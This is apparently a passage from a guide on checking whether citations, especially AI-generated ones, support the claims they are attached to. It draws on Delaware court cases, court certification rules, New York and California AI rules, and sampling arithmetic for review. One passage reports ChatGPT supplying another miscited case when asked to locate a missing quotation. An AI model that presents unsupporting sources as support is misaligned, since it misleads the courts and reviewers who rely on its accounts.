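A reviewer who suspects a quotation is false can search for it well beyond the cited document. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Daniel Jaiyong An v. Archblock, Inc* (2025), a man representing himself filed a motion about discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. He attributed the sentence "A party cannot unilaterally decide to stay discovery" to an opinion called *Deutsch*. Vice Chancellor Will did not find it there, then searched a database of all state and federal cases and found it only in the man's own motion.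 She also noted that *Deutsch* was about a request for an arrest warrant, so the opinion was unlikely to make the same point in different words.

### What counts as a repair

A writer can repair an unsupported citation by rewriting the claim to match the source, finding another source that supports it, or deleting the claim. Rewriting suits a claim that the source contradicts or only partly supports, such as the one about $30 billion. If the source doesn't address the claim but the claim is probably true, as with the one about the board of directors, the writer can look for another source, which then has to be checked using all seven steps. If the search finds no support, the writer should delete the claim.

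The reviewer should then reread the conclusions the memo drew from the claim. If a small bank had decided to stop validating its models because it was "exempt", correcting the sentence would fix little unless the bank also revisited that decision. Anyone who has already acted on the earlier version also needs to know about the change.

Making a claim vaguer can be mistaken for correcting it. "SR 26-2 discusses smaller banks" would pass a check of whether the source supports it, but it gives the reader nothing to act on.

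Asking the same model to fix the citation does not solve the problem. In *An*, Will asked ChatGPT for a Delaware decision containing the missing quotation, and it returned *Terramar*. The motion had already miscited *Terramar* on the court's power to settle discovery disputes, although that opinion was about a motion to dismiss and did not involve discovery. This is one anecdote, but it fits the GANDR test, where forcing a model to keep rewriting made its answers worse. A model can still suggest sources to check, provided a person opens each one.

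Removing the quotation marks does not fix the problem either, as the corrected brief in *Leiske* showed. The man in *An* tried a similar defence, telling the court that some of his quotations were "paraphrased rather than verbatim" but that the principles were "directly relevant and on point". Will found this untrue. She wrote that she would have been inclined to let him refile the motion if he had been forthright, but because of this reply she denied it permanently.

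### Rules that require a support check

In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Order Requiring Certification on Use of Generative AI* (2025), Will also required the man to include a sworn statement with any further filing he prepared with generative AI. He had to name the tool, identify the parts it had created, and confirm that a human had reviewed them. The review had to establish that each citation was accurate and that "the authority stands for the cited proposition". Nobody could truthfully swear to that after checking only that the authority exists.

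Eight months later, in *Dorsey v. Jones* (2025), a magistrate in the same court, the Delaware Court of Chancery, imposed nearly identical terms on another party. His order has "provision" where Will's has "proposition", which is probably a slip. Each order binds one party in one case and covers only filings prepared with AI. Neither judge required the party to keep a record of the review, so a false certification could be hard to detect unless someone opened the sources.

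Broader rules are less clear about support:

- New York's statewide rule on AI in court papers took effect on June 1, 2026. As described in Mondaq's *New York’s Part 161*, anyone who uses AI has to ensure that the paper contains no "fabricated or fictitious cases, statutes, or other material". A real case that the writer has misdescribed may fall outside those words, although lawyers' older professional duties still cover it.
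- Some judges in New York County go further. According to National Law Review's *Citation Not Found*, the most common of their rules has lawyers certify either that they used no AI or that someone reviewed the AI's content for accuracy.
- California's SB 574 takes effect on January 1, 2027. Dechert's *Scrutiny Of AI At The Bar* (2026) reports that lawyers will have to take "reasonable steps" to verify AI-generated material and correct anything "erroneous or hallucinated". "Erroneous" seems broad enough to include unsupported citations, but the legislature did not define "reasonable steps".

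A New York bill, S.10741, would make it misconduct for a judge to rely knowingly or recklessly on fabricated legal authority in a ruling. State Senator Michelle Hinchey introduced it on November 16, 2026. Offenders could face sanctions or referral for possible impeachment, according to *NY Bill Takes Aim At Judges' Use Of Fake AI Legal Authority* (Berg, 2026).

Accounts of the New York bill differ on whether it covers unsupported citations. Queens Daily Eagle's *New bill aims to hold NY judges accountable for AI-generated court errors* (2026) describes fabricated authority as law that does not exist. Brinsa and Bot Mutiny's *New York Bill Targets Judges Who Use Fabricated Legal Sources* (2026) both say the bill also covers materially false descriptions of real decisions. Bot Mutiny is a small website that lists the bill's text among its sources. The broader reading is probably right, because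 these two accounts are more specific about the definition, but anyone citing the bill on this point should read its text first.

The Post Journal headline *New bill aims to keep AI out of court opinions* (2026) is also misleading, since the article reports that using AI would not in itself be misconduct. It adds that the bill does not count good-faith interpretation or immaterial clerical errors as misconduct. The state's judicial conduct commission would have to consider how many false authorities there were, whether they affected the result, and what verification procedures or training applied. In mid-November the bill was in the Senate Rules Committee, and Hinchey plans to push for it in the 2027 session.

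None of these rules applies to a bank's internal memo. A bank could still use the wording of Will's order in its own sign-off form and add a line for the document's status.

### How to divide limited time

A reviewer who cannot check everything should first check every claim that would change the decision if it were false. The $30 billion claim meets this test at a small bank, but might only be background at a very large one. Hinchey's bill uses a similar test. According to Bot Mutiny, the bill treats a false authority as material if it could affect the legal analysis, the outcome or a party's substantial rights.

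The reviewer can then check a random sample of the remaining citations. If 5% of a large collection were bad, the chance of drawing 60 good citations in a row would be 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. A sample of 60 with no bad citations is therefore fairly strong evidence that the error rate is below about 5%. For a sample of *n* citations with no bad ones, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n*.

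| Citations sampled, none of them bad | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 150 | 2.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

A clean sample of 60 sets an upper bound on the share of bad citations but does not estimate it, so a collection of 1,000 might contain none or nearly 50. A single bad citation in the sample would raise the bound to about 7.7%. It would also be a reason to check everything else from the same writer, tool or source, since the same misreading may appear many times.

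The arithmetic assumes that the sample is random and that the reviewer makes no mistakes. The sample can be drawn at random from a numbered list of all the remaining citations, but 60 citations from one convenient memo are not a random sample. Avoiding reviewer mistakes is harder, since even the legal analysts in Verma's test sometimes disagreed with the intended answers. If reviewers catch only four out of five bad citations, the bound when they find none in a sample of 60 rises from 4.9% to about 6.1%.

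Sampling works much better for a large collection than for a single memo. If a memo has 30 background citations and a reviewer finds no errors in ten of them, the reviewer can rule out more than six bad citations in the memo at the same level of confidence, but not fewer. A compliance team would learn more by sampling from all of a quarter's memos combined.

Software can help the reviewer decide where to look first. It can confirm the wording of quotations, compare letter numbers with a list of current letters, and flag citations that seem unsupported, but it cannot establish that a paraphrase is accurate. In the worked example based on Verma's results, about one in 42 of the citations that the checker passed was bad. The reviewer should read the flagged citations, then draw the random sample from those that passed. A person should check any claim that is critical to a decision, whatever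 the software reports.

### Does full checking cancel the time saved?

The most practical objection to checking every citation by hand is that it uses up the time a language model saves in writing a memo. If the model saves three hours on a memo with 40 citations, checks of four and a half minutes each would use up the whole saving. That may be enough time to check a short letter the reviewer already knows, but probably not a statute with separate regulations. These numbers are only an illustration, since none of the studies covered here timed a support check.

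Some of the time AI appeared to save was never really saved. Someone who writes a memo without AI has to read the sources to describe them. If using the model saved three hours because the writer skipped that reading, the writer still has to do it. Rovini (2026) makes a related point in *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era* about lawyers, who had to confirm their authorities long before AI existed. He recommends opening the primary source for every cited case, checking the quotations and having a supervisor document the approval.

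That standard makes sense for court filings. Rovini describes a New York appeal, *LeTennier*, in which counsel suggested that most of the citations were accurate, and the court found this incompatible with basic duties of candour. A lawyer's signature covers the whole brief, so showing that a random sample of citations was accurate would be no defence.

The objection is stronger for internal documents. Before AI, few banks probably checked every citation in every memo, although people misreport sources too. Checking the claims a decision depends on and a sample of the rest seems a reasonable compromise, as long as the bank accepts that some background citations will be wrong.

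A bank can also reduce the work of checking citations. If the writer gives a pinpoint reference and quotes the deciding words for every citation, the reviewer can start from a specific sentence, but must still read the surrounding text and footnotes. Once someone has checked and recorded what SR 26-2 says about the $30 billion threshold, a reviewer who sees the same claim in another memo only has to compare it with the record and check the document's current status again. The simplest way to save time is to cite less. A model asked for a well-sourced memo may add references that no decision depends on, and deleting those takes less time than checking them.
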